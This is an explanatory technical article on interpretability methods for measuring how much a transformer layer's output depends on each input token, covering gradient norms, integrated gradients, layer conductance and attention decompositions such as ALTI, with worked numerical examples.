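# Measuring which input tokens a transformer layer depends on

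## What it means for a layer to depend on a token

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words or fragments of words. It passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector, a list of numbers, for every position. The vector at a position starts as a representation of the token there. In later layers it usually carries information about other tokens too, so the vector at "bank" may depend on whether "river" or "loan" appeared ten words earlier.

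Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, measure which tokens a layer depends on to find out how much of the context the layer uses, or at what depth a model joins the fragments of a name. "Depends on" can mean that a token can affect a vector, that changing the token would change the vector, or that part of the vector came from the token. A method that measures one of these accurately can be badly wrong about another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a layer works.

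### Inside a layer

The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that the layers update. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which both add their results to the stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the sublayers have added so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). "The output of a layer" can therefore mean either the whole stream after the layer, which includes the current token's embedding as a term, or only what the layer added.

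Most current models normalise the stream before each sublayer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, only divides by their root mean square. Both use only the vector at the position being normalised.

Attention is where positions meet. In a single attention head, three learned matrices turn the normalised vector at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight with which position t reads from position i is

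aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d), with j running from 1 to t,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax function, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. The sum stops at t because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each position read from itself and from earlier positions only. The head then adds up the values in proportion to the weights, Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. A layer runs many such heads side by side and adds all their outputs.

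Unlike attention, the MLP takes only the vector at one position as input. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the MLP as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is that vector. The formula applies a linear map, sets negative numbers to zero, and applies a second linear map. Newer models use other nonlinear functions but still apply the MLP to each position separately. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) builds its analysis on the same arrangement, in which tokens interact only in the attention sublayer. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a model with no layers. Such a model cannot bring in other tokens, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which.

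An MLP's output can depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one, because its input is the residual stream, to which attention has already written. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied both sublayers in Llama 2-7B. Busigin and Pinter split ordinary words in two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and copied internal vectors from a run in which the model recovered the whole word into a run on another word in which it failed. When the two words shared their last fragment and differed in the first, copying one early layer's attention output at the last fragment closed 53% of the gap between the runs. When they shared the first fragment and differed in the last, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention carries over a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the signal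 already present at the last fragment.

The rule that only attention moves information between positions has exceptions in some recent models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Engram that computes a row number from the current token and the few tokens just before it. The module fetches the vector stored in that row of a large table, scales it by a gate, and adds it to the stream. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), two released models have layers of this kind. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses strings of up to four tokens for the lookup, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses up to three. When Chen and colleagues set the DeepSeek model's tables to zero, it lost 36.8 points on PopQA, a test of facts about little-known entities. Because the row number is computed from the tokens' identities and not their embeddings,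 a measurement that slightly changes an earlier token's embedding doesn't affect the lookup, while one that replaces the token does.

Hybrid models are the other exception. They replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward from position to position. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a token in such a layer can change how fast the traces of everything before it decay, so it can alter later outputs even if none of its own content reaches them.

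### An example with two tokens

The differences between measurements are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. This one has one attention head and two tokens. The earlier token's embedding is the single number x₁ = 3, and the current token's is x₂ = 1. Every weight matrix is the number 1, and there is no normalisation or MLP. The query at the current position is therefore x₂, and each token's key and value both equal its embedding.

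The two scores are x₂·x₁ = 3 and x₂·x₂ = 1. Softmax turns them into the attention weights a₁ = e³/(e³ + e) = 0.881 and a₂ = 0.119. Adding the residual stream gives the output at the current position:

y = x₂ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 + 0.881·3 + 0.119·1 = 3.762.

The current token, x₂, affects y in three ways: it is the residual term, it supplies a key and a value like any token the head reads from, and it supplies the query. The query appears in both scores, so changing x₂ also changes how much the head takes from x₁. The earlier token, x₁, affects y only through its key and value, so changing it does not change the query.

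Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a head of any size, an earlier position can affect the head's output only through its key and value. This result is about positions, which are not quite the same as tokens in a deep model. By the second layer, the stream at the current position may already contain information about an earlier token, added by the first layer. Because the second layer computes its query from that stream, the earlier token can also affect the output through the query.

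### Reach, sensitivity and contribution

A token is within reach of a layer output if some path through the network leads from the token to the output. The architecture determines this before training. In the example, both tokens are within reach of the output at the second position, but the causal mask puts x₂ out of reach of the output at the first. With full attention, a single layer puts every token within reach of every later position.

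Many models save memory by restricting most of their layers to a window of recent positions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model with a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. A stack of such layers reaches further back than a single layer, because each layer reads vectors that already contain what the layer below gathered. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) show in *Thinking Outside the Box* that L layers with a window of W tokens reach back at most L(W − 1) positions. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows and one layer with full attention. Together, its first three layers can reach back 6,141 tokens, and the fourth can reach the whole context.

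DeLise and Cromelin call this possible dependence, and their results support the qualification. They ran five models with a memory of only the latest 512 positions and asked for a code word that had just dropped out of it. None of the models could still attend to the code word directly, but all five still had a path from it through the positions in between. With four answers to choose from, the smallest model was right in 32% of trials, not much better than guessing, while Muse Glimmer was right every time. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) likewise distinguishes the nominal reach of stacked windows from an effective reach that grows much more slowly and favours recent tokens. Reach can therefore rule tokens out, but it doesn't show whether a layer depends on the tokens that remain.

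Sensitivity is how much a layer's output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. Researchers usually measure it with gradients, but they can also measure it more coarsely by replacing the token entirely. Contribution is the part of the output vector that comes from a given token. It can be defined for attention because an attention output is a sum with one term per position. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) divides up the attention output and the residual stream together in this way, building on an earlier proposal to score each position by the length of its term.

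The token that supplies most of a vector is often the one whose alteration changes it most, but it need not be. If x₁ is 0 in the two-token example and x₂ stays at 1, the earlier token's term is a₁·0, so it supplies nothing. It still receives an attention weight of 0.269, which leaves 0.731 for the current token, and y is 1.731. If the earlier token were missing, the current token would receive all the attention and y would be 2. The earlier token therefore lowers y by 0.269 because it takes attention from the current token, even though its own term is zero.

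A token can also matter to the output when the gradient with respect to it is zero. When x₁ is about −0.28, the earlier token's term is −0.06, a small part of y. Raising x₁ slightly raises that token's value, but it also moves attention weight to it from the current token, whose value is higher, at 1. These two effects cancel exactly at this point, so a slight change in x₁ in either direction leaves y where it was, and the gradient is zero.

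Attention weights measure neither sensitivity nor contribution, although they are easy to read off a model. Xu and colleagues prove that for any attention pattern, even one that puts nearly all its weight on a single position, there are heads with that pattern whose output does not respond to that position at all. This happens whenever the matrices applied to the value send it to zero.

Above the first layer, an attention head reads vectors that already mix information from several tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) object to the common habit of visualizing attention between these vectors as attention between words. They also object to adding up the attention a position receives across layers, since the position may hold a different mixture in each. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) computes two sets of scores for heads in BERT, an older model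 whose positions can read in both directions. One set is computed with respect to the vectors entering the head, and the other with respect to the tokens at the bottom of the model. The first describes what the head does locally, while only the second measures dependence on tokens, because it follows each token through all the layers in between.

### Layer outputs and predictions

Much of the work on attribution explains the model's prediction rather than the output of a single layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines input attribution as estimating what each input token contributes to that prediction. The model predicts the next token by turning the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, then applying a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. An attribution of the prediction therefore covers the whole network,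 including every layer above the one being studied.

Those higher layers may not use the information a lower layer has gathered. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information that other layers wrote to the stream. A vector in the middle of the network can therefore depend heavily on a token that has no bearing on the next word. The vector may also matter only for a word much later in the text, once a later position attends to it. Conversely, a token can determine the prediction through other positions without changing a given layer's output.

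The final softmax can also hide a dependence on the input. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient of the output token's log-probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model is nearly certain, almost every input therefore looks irrelevant. In their data, Qwen3-8B gave the output token more than 99% probability in one out of five outputs. They construct an example with two candidate tokens, one with a score of 20u and the other with a score of 0, where u is the input. At u = 1, the gradient of the log-probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, but changing u to −1 reverses the model's choice. The gradient of the first token's score before the softmax is 20, which shows the dependence clearly.

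Attributing a layer output avoids that problem, since the calculation stops before the vocabulary is involved. Brunner and colleagues did this for BERT with a method called Hidden Token Attribution, which takes gradients of the model's hidden vectors instead of its final output. But a layer output is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and each entry responds differently to each entry of each token's embedding, so the researcher has to choose how to combine these responses into one number per token.

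## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Differentiating a layer output with respect to one token's embedding gives a matrix, because both are vectors. If each vector has d entries, the matrix has d rows and d columns. The number in row a and column b is how fast entry a of the layer output changes as entry b of the embedding changes. This matrix is called the token's Jacobian block. Every token in the context has its own block, and in BERT-Base, where d is 768, each block holds 589,824 numbers. Gradient methods differ mainly in how they reduce each block to a score.

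### From Jacobian blocks to a dependence profile

A measurement takes four steps:

1. Choose the layer output h. This means choosing a layer and a position, and deciding whether h is the whole residual stream or only what the layer added to it.
2. Differentiate h with respect to the embedding xᵢ of every token, which gives one Jacobian block Jᵢ = ∂h/∂xᵢ per token.
3. Reduce each block to a single number.
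4. Divide these numbers by their sum, so that they form a dependence profile that adds up to 1.

In the two-token example, every vector is a single number, so each Jacobian block is too and the third step has nothing to do. The earlier token is x₁ = 3, the current token is x₂ = 1, and the output is y = 3.762. Since the two attention weights sum to 1, the output simplifies to y = 2x₂ + a₁(x₁ − x₂), and its derivatives are

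∂y/∂x₁ = a₁ + a₁a₂x₂(x₁ − x₂) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091,

∂y/∂x₂ = 1 + a₂ + a₁a₂(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − 2x₂) = 1 + 0.119 + 0.210 = 1.329.

The standalone attention weights, 0.881 and 0.119, are the effect of changing a token's value while attention stays fixed. The terms containing a₁a₂, which happen to be equal here, come from the resulting shift in attention. The 1 in the second line comes from the residual term.

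Dividing by the sum gives the earlier token 45% of the sensitivity and the current token 55%. If the researcher had chosen only what the attention head adds as the output in the first step, the residual term would drop out, the current token's gradient would fall to 0.329, and the earlier token's share would rise to 77%. Both profiles are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which output the researcher chose could draw opposite conclusions about which token matters more. In a real model, the residual term adds an identity matrix to the current token's block, so including or excluding it changes the profile at every layer.

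Hidden Token Attribution, the method that Brunner and colleagues applied to BERT, follows these steps with the whole stream as the layer output. For the vector eⱼˡ at position j after layer l, the share of input token i is

cᵢⱼˡ = ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xᵢ‖₂ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xₖ‖₂,

where k runs over all input tokens. Brunner and colleagues motivate the formula with a first-order Taylor expansion: for a small change ΔX in the embeddings, the network's output changes by roughly the gradient times ΔX. They take a norm because they want the size of the effect and not its direction. For a vector, the symbol ‖·‖₂ has one meaning, but for a matrix it can stand either for the root of the summed squares of all entries or for the largest singular value. The two can rank tokens differently, so anyone repeating the measurement should state which one they used.

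Brunner and colleagues call these shares contributions, but in the terms used here they are sensitivities. A share of 0.3 means that the norm of the token's gradient is 30% of the summed gradient norms, not that 30% of the vector came from the token. In the two-token example, the earlier token supplies 70% of the output (a₁x₁ = 2.642 of 3.762), but its share of the sensitivity is 45%.

Dividing by the sum also discards the overall strength of the response, so a layer output that hardly responds to any token can have the same profile as one that responds strongly to all of them. Shares depend on the length of the text too. The sentences Brunner and colleagues used for BERT had between 26 and 92 tokens, so an even split would give each token 3.8% in the shortest and 1.1% in the longest. A token's share can fall because other tokens' gradients grew, even if its own gradient did not change. The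 raw norms are therefore worth keeping alongside the shares.

Finally, the gradient describes only small changes. Raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 raises y by 0.109, as the gradient predicts. Lowering x₁ from 3 to 0 lowers y by 2.031, not the 3.272 that the gradient predicts, because attention moves to the current token as x₁ falls. Changing one word to another is usually a large step in embedding space, so the gradient doesn't reliably predict its effect.

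### Reducing a block to one number

The most common reduction is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the block's entries. It measures the typical response to a nudge in a random direction. For a nudge of length 1, the mean squared change in the layer output is the squared Frobenius norm divided by d. The largest singular value measures the largest response that any nudge of length 1 can produce. A third option is to pick a direction v in the space of layer outputs and measure only the changes along it.

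These choices can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose a layer output has two entries, token A's block has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and token B's has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2.5).

| Reduction | Token A | Token B | Backward passes per layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 3.00 | 3.20 | d |
| Frobenius norm, estimated with random projections | about 3.00 | about 3.20 | one per projection |
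| Largest singular value | 3.00 | 2.50 | d, if computed from the full block |
| Projection on the first entry | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Projection on the second entry | 0 | 2.50 | 1 |

A backward pass starts from one scalar and computes its gradient with respect to every input embedding at once. Starting from one entry of h gives one row of every token's block, so computing the full blocks takes d passes. For BERT-Base and a sentence of 58 tokens, the average length in Brunner and colleagues' data, computing exact blocks for all positions in one layer takes 768 × 58 = 44,544 passes.

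Random projections avoid most of this work. The researcher draws a vector v whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, then differentiates vᵀh instead of a single entry of h. The squared length of the resulting gradient for token i, ‖vᵀJᵢ‖², equals the squared Frobenius norm of Jᵢ on average, because the cross terms between rows average to zero. For example, a block with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a squared Frobenius norm of 3. Using v = (1, 1) gives 5 and v = (1, −1) gives 1, so their mean is 3. This method is Hutchinson's estimator, and each random vector is called a probe.

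Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, used this estimator to measure how a model's output scores depend on each input embedding. Their matrices have one row for every vocabulary item, so exact computation was infeasible. In one experiment they used 8 probes at each of 128 sampled output positions per document. The accuracy of 8 probes depends on the block's singular values. With normally distributed probes, the standard error of the squared norm is about 50% if one singular value dominates, but only about 7% if 50 are equally large. Repeating the estimate with fresh probes shows whether the ranking of tokens is stable.

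Even this took too much compute for Maiorca and colleagues to run on all 16 models they wanted to compare, so for those they used the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token, which needs one pass per output position. This gradient combines the block's rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, and they describe it as a proxy for the block norm. It also reintroduces the problem of gradients vanishing when the softmax is confident.

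### Choosing a direction

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) build a family of methods on the projection. They score token i as ‖vᵀJᵢ‖₂, where v is a direction that the researcher chooses for its meaning. They prove that this score is the largest first-order change along v that a nudge of unit length to the token's embedding can cause. A small nudge δ changes the layer output by about Jᵢδ, and the part of that change along v is vᵀJᵢδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖vᵀJᵢ‖₂ times the length of δ, with equality when δ points along Jᵢᵀv. For one output position, a single backward pass from the scalar vᵀh gives the scores of all tokens. On an NVIDIA RTX A4000, they timed one such pass at 0.027 seconds, against 0.069 seconds for running the model forward.

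They study the final vector, from which the model computes its next-token scores, and propose three directions:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of the output matrix that belongs to a chosen word. The score is then the length of the gradient of that word's score before the softmax.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself. It measures which tokens change the vector's length, which controls how sharply the predicted distribution peaks.
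- Fisher Scope uses the direction along which a small change in the final vector alters the whole predicted distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of a matrix that the method computes from the predicted probabilities and the output matrix.

Fisher Scope needs this indirect approach because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the natural measure of change between two distributions, is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is therefore zero for every token, and the first informative term in its Taylor expansion is the second-order one.

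The choice of direction can change which tokens matter most. In one example with Llama 3.2 1B, the prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the token "Columbia", while the prediction "conservative" depended most on "the South". A token that rotates the final vector without lengthening it gets a Temperature Scope score of zero, however large the rotation. Even the leading direction, which Fisher Scope uses, accounted for only about 37% of the predicted distribution's total sensitivity to changes in the final vector across 1,000 passages. The top ten directions together accounted for about 65%.

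The calculation works equally well for a layer in the middle of the network, but the researcher needs a meaningful direction in that layer, such as one along which a trained classifier separates singular from plural subjects. Without such a direction, the Frobenius norm is safer because it does not favour any direction of the layer output.

### Embedding size and normalisation

Gradients measure the response to a nudge of fixed length, but token embeddings vary in length. A nudge of 0.1 is a larger relative change to a short embedding than to a long one, and because of normalisation, this difference affects the scores.

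RMSNorm, leaving out its learned scale, divides an embedding x by its root mean square r. The derivative is (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²), where I is the identity matrix, so the factor 1/r makes the gradient smaller for longer embeddings. For example, RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.85, 1.13), so the attention head receives the same input from either. But a change of 0.1 perpendicular to the embedding moves the normalised vector by 0.028 in the first case and 0.014 in the second, so the token with the longer embedding would have half the gradient score.

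Multiplying each block's norm by the length of the token's embedding corrects for this. The score then measures the response to a change of a fixed percentage of the embedding. The correction is exact in the first attention sublayer. Later layers read a stream to which earlier sublayers have added their results, so the embedding's length no longer cancels completely. For a single layer, one can instead differentiate with respect to the vectors after normalisation. Maiorca and colleagues point out that these have roughly constant length, and rely on this when they compare attention with Jacobian norms. Above the first layer, though, these vectors correspond to positions and no longer to individual tokens.

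The term in brackets, I − xxᵀ/‖x‖², removes the part of a nudge that points along x, because changing the embedding's length doesn't change the normalised result. Layer normalisation also removes the effect of length, as well as the effect of adding a constant to all entries.

Normalisation also matters at the output. If we measure the layer output after the next normalisation step, that step scales every token's block by the same factor, which cancels in the shares. But it also discards changes along the output's own direction, which can affect some tokens more than others and so change the shares.

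### Gradient times input

A gradient alone doesn't account for how far the token's embedding is from zero. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which gives Jᵢxᵢ for a layer output or a dot product for a scalar. The result is a linear estimate of how much the output would lose if the embedding shrank to zero. Unlike a norm, it has a sign, which is why Brunner and colleagues consider it the natural choice for analysing whether a token counts for or against a decision.

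In the two-token example, gradient times input gives 3 × 1.091 = 3.272 for the earlier token and 1 × 1.329 = 1.329 for the current one. The sum is 4.602, well above the output of 3.762. The sum would equal the output if y were a linear function of the embeddings with no constant term, but y is not linear because the attention weights also depend on the embeddings.

Normalisation causes a more serious problem. RMSNorm removes the length of an embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly has no effect on the first attention sublayer. In a model that adds no position vectors to its embeddings, Jᵢxᵢ is therefore zero in that sublayer for every token, even one that determines the whole output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. In models such as BERT, which do add position vectors, the gradient is the same whether the researcher multiplies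 it by the word's embedding alone or by the sum, but the result differs.

The name also covers two different formulas. One takes the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. The other, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline for their own methods, multiplies the two entry by entry and takes the length of the resulting vector. With an embedding of (1, 2) and a gradient of (2, −1), the dot product is 0, but the entry-by-entry product is (2, −2), which has length 2.83. The second formula avoids the cancellation caused by normalisation, but its result has no sign and doesn't estimate what would happen if the token's embedding shrank.

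Maiorca and colleagues compared their 16 models by correlating each model's scores with the average of the other models' scores on the same documents. The correlation was 0.77 for plain gradient lengths and 0.66 for gradient times input. The lower correlation suggests that multiplying by the input brings in something specific to each model, possibly the layout of its embeddings, although agreement between models does not prove that a measurement is correct.

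### Integrated gradients

Gradient times input overshoots in the example because it uses the gradient at one point only. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For text models they suggest the zero embedding as the baseline. Applied to a layer output, the score of token i is

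IGᵢ = [ ∫₀¹ Jᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα ] (xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and all tokens move together. The result is one vector per token, as wide as the layer output. To get a signed number, the researcher can project these vectors on a direction v.

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the layer output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the layer output changes with α at the rate Σᵢ Jᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) at each point on the path, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change h(x) − h(x′). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives the proof for scalar functions and notes that the gradient must exist and be continuous. Networks with kinks, such as those that use a maximum, can violate this condition. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink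 wherever its inputs are equal, and they are equal at every point on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

In the two-token example, the path from zero passes through the inputs 3α and α. The earlier token's gradient rises from 0.5 at the start to 1.091 at the end and averages 0.764, so its score is 3 × 0.764 = 2.29. The current token's gradient starts at 1.5, ends at 1.329 and averages 1.469, so its score is 1.47. The two scores add up to y, as they should, because y is zero at the baseline.

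| Measurement | Earlier token | Current token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.091 | 1.329 | 2.420 |
| Gradient times input | 3.272 | 1.329 | 4.602 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.29 | 1.47 | 3.76 |
| Output y | | | 3.762 |

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives 20 to 300 steps as typical, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the inventors of the method found this range enough to come within 5% of the integral. If the gradient is taken at the far end of each step, 20 steps give 2.337 and 1.465 in the example, which sum to 3.802, about 1% too high. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step instead brings the sum to 3.762. With a single step and the gradient taken at its far end, the calculation is gradient times input.

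Each step needs its own backward pass, so 20 steps take about 20 times as much compute as a gradient along one direction. Computing the full vectors for all d directions increases this by a further factor of d. Researchers can check the numerical error by comparing the sum of the scores with h(x) − h(x′). This check only works before taking norms. Liu and colleagues, for example, reduce each token's integrated gradient to its length, and these lengths do not generally add up to the change in the output.

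The scores can have the correct sum without dividing it sensibly between the tokens. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out, an input that equals its baseline always gets a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. In the earlier version of the example with x₁ = 0, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore give that token a score of zero, although its presence lowers y and its plain gradient is 0.072. A different baseline would give different scores.

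The path can also cause trouble in language models, since most of it consists of scaled-down embeddings that the model never saw in training. In the "Columbia" example, Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the zero baseline, at α of about 0.01, were large and concentrated on the first few positions. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of many models to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever they are. Around the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The final scores favoured early tokens and obscured "Columbia". The view that "Columbia" is the decisive token is partly their own reading of the sentence, but gradients from near-zero inputs dominate the scores, which is a problem whichever token should rank first.

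Normalisation can also make the numerical sum fail. Scaling all embeddings by α barely changes the first attention sublayer's input until α is so small that the constant in the denominator matters. If the embeddings have a root mean square of 1 and the constant is 10⁻⁶, the normalised vectors are already within 0.02% of their final values at α = 0.05, the first point of a 20-step grid. Nearly all of the sublayer's change happens before that point, so the scores add up to almost nothing. Comparing their sum with h(x) − h(x′) reveals the error. Placing more steps near zero, or starting from a replacement word instead of zero, can fix it.

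### Layer conductance

Layer conductance is a variant of integrated gradients that follows a token's effect through a layer and on to the model's prediction. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, adapted it from earlier work by Dhamdhere and colleagues to score individual tokens. With f as the score of the predicted next token before the softmax, they define the conductance of layer l for token s as

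Condₗ(s) = (xₛ − x′ₛ) ∫₀¹ Σₙ (∂f/∂n)(∂n/∂xₛ) dα,

where n runs over the neurons of the layer and the derivatives are those at the point α on the path. The factor ∂n/∂xₛ is the layer's sensitivity to the token. The factor ∂f/∂n is the prediction's sensitivity to the layer, and it makes conductance a different quantity from everything above.

Suppose that in the two-token example the later layers compute the prediction f = −2y. The conductances are then −2 times the integrated gradients, about −4.59 and −2.94. If the later layers don't use y, both conductances are zero, even though y depends on the two tokens exactly as before. A low conductance can therefore mean either that the layer doesn't respond to the token or that the rest of the network doesn't use the response. Rahimi and colleagues use conductance to study how each layer weights positions when the model predicts the next word, which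 suits the method because the question is about predictions.

Rahimi and colleagues divide each token's conductance by the sum over all tokens, then add up the shares of fragments that belong to the same word. The division works well when all the scores have the same sign. If they don't, the sum can be close to zero. For example, scores of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so they become shares of 30 and −29.

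The other detail is which neurons the sum includes. Everything that reaches the prediction from the input passes through the residual stream. If n runs over the whole stream at every position, the chain rule reduces the sum to ∂f/∂xₛ, and conductance equals the ordinary integrated gradient of the prediction at every layer. Only numerical error could then make layers differ. Rahimi and colleagues find profiles that change with depth, so their scores probably measure only part of this sum, such as the effect that passes through each position of the layer. That kind of score would describe a position rather than the token that started there.

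## Dividing a layer's output among the tokens

A decomposition splits a layer's actual output into one vector per token, so that the vectors add up to the output, whereas a gradient measures how the output would respond if a token changed. The split is possible because most of a transformer layer is linear. Only the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the MLP's activation function depend on the input nonlinearly. If we record the values these took during a run and treat them as constants, only additions and matrix multiplications remain, and they act on each token's part separately.

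In the two-token example, fixing the attention weights at 0.881 and 0.119 makes the output y = 0.881x₁ + 1.119x₂. The earlier token's part is 0.881 × 3 ≈ 2.642. The current token's part is 1.119, of which 1 comes from the residual term and 0.119 from the head attending to the current position. Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to y = 3.762.

### The attention block as a sum of vectors

In a full-sized head, let f(xⱼ) be the value at position j after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the width of the stream. The head's output at position i is then

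Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ).

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score each position by the length of its term, ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. A position with a large attention weight gets a low score if its transformed vector is short. For a layer with several heads, they add each position's terms across heads before taking the length, since those terms can reinforce or cancel each other.

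Kobayashi and colleagues compared these lengths with attention weights in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The two differed most for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and receives a lot of attention in many heads. Its transformed vector tended to be short where its attention weight was high (rank correlation −0.69), while for ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. A head that attends mostly to the separator therefore adds little to the stream. They take this as support for an earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, although the attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

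The attention block also contains a residual connection and, in BERT, a layer normalisation after it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the decomposition to both. The residual connection is simple, because it adds xᵢ to the current position's own term. Call the resulting terms yⱼ and their sum y. Write m(y) and s(y) for the mean and standard deviation of y's entries. Layer normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned vector β. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each term can have its own mean subtracted. The standard deviation does not split up in this way, but it is a single number, and every term can be divided by it. This gives

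LN(y) = Σⱼ γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) + β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The equation is exact, but β does not belong to any token, and Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out of their scores.

The same approach works for models that normalise before attention, but the scaling happens in a different place. Each position's vector is divided by its own recorded factor before it becomes a value, and the residual term is added without scaling.

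### How much one block mixes

Kobayashi and colleagues use this split to measure how much of the output comes from other positions. They add up all the terms from other positions, and C is the length of the result. P is the length of the current position's own term, including the residual. The context-mixing ratio is C / (C + P). In the two-token example, it is 2.642 / (2.642 + 1.119), or 70%.

In trained models it was much lower. The averages below are for Wikipedia text, and each row comes from a different way of analyzing the same attention blocks.

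| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and residual, weighted equally | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention vectors and residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention vectors, residual and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A block mostly preserves what was already at a position, once the residual and the lengths of the vectors are counted. Attention weights alone make it look as if the block replaces nearly everything there with context. In BERT-base, the matrices that produce f(x) shrink a typical vector to about 88% of its length. When a head attends to short vectors, such as the separator's, its output shrinks further. The learned scale in the layer normalisation also gives the residual more weight.

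Individual values varied widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. The ratio was higher in early layers than in late ones, and higher in small models than in large ones (37% in BERT-tiny, 15% in BERT-large). In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, it was 19–30% for the mask token, which stands in for a hidden word, and 15–20% overall. The higher ratio for the mask token makes sense, because its own embedding carries no information about which word is missing.

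Small amounts of mixing add up over twelve layers, so the final vector may not come mostly from its own token even if the ratio is low in each block. The ratio also leaves out the MLP. Because C is the length of a sum, context terms that point in opposite directions reduce it even if each is long. All the models measured were masked language models, which read in both directions, so the percentages may not hold for models that generate text from left to right.

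### Scoring a part by its closeness to the whole

A term's length does not indicate whether it points towards the output, and a long term can be almost entirely cancelled by another. ALTI, introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, uses the same decomposition of the attention block but scores each term by how close it is to the whole output.

If Tⱼ is the term from position j and yᵢ the block's output at position i, ALTI first computes the distance dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tⱼ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is

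cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ).

A term as far from the output as the zero vector, or further, scores zero. In the two-token example the scores are 70% and 30%, the same as the shares by length, because both parts are positive numbers and nothing cancels. The methods differ when terms point in different directions. Suppose three terms add up to the output (3, 0):

| Term | Vector | Length | Distance to output | ALTI score before division |
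|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 4 | 0 |
| C | (0, −2) | 2.00 | 5 | 0 |

By length, B ranks first and C ties with A, although most of B and all of C cancel out. ALTI attributes the entire output to A, which understates B's contribution, since B supplies a third of the output's first entry.

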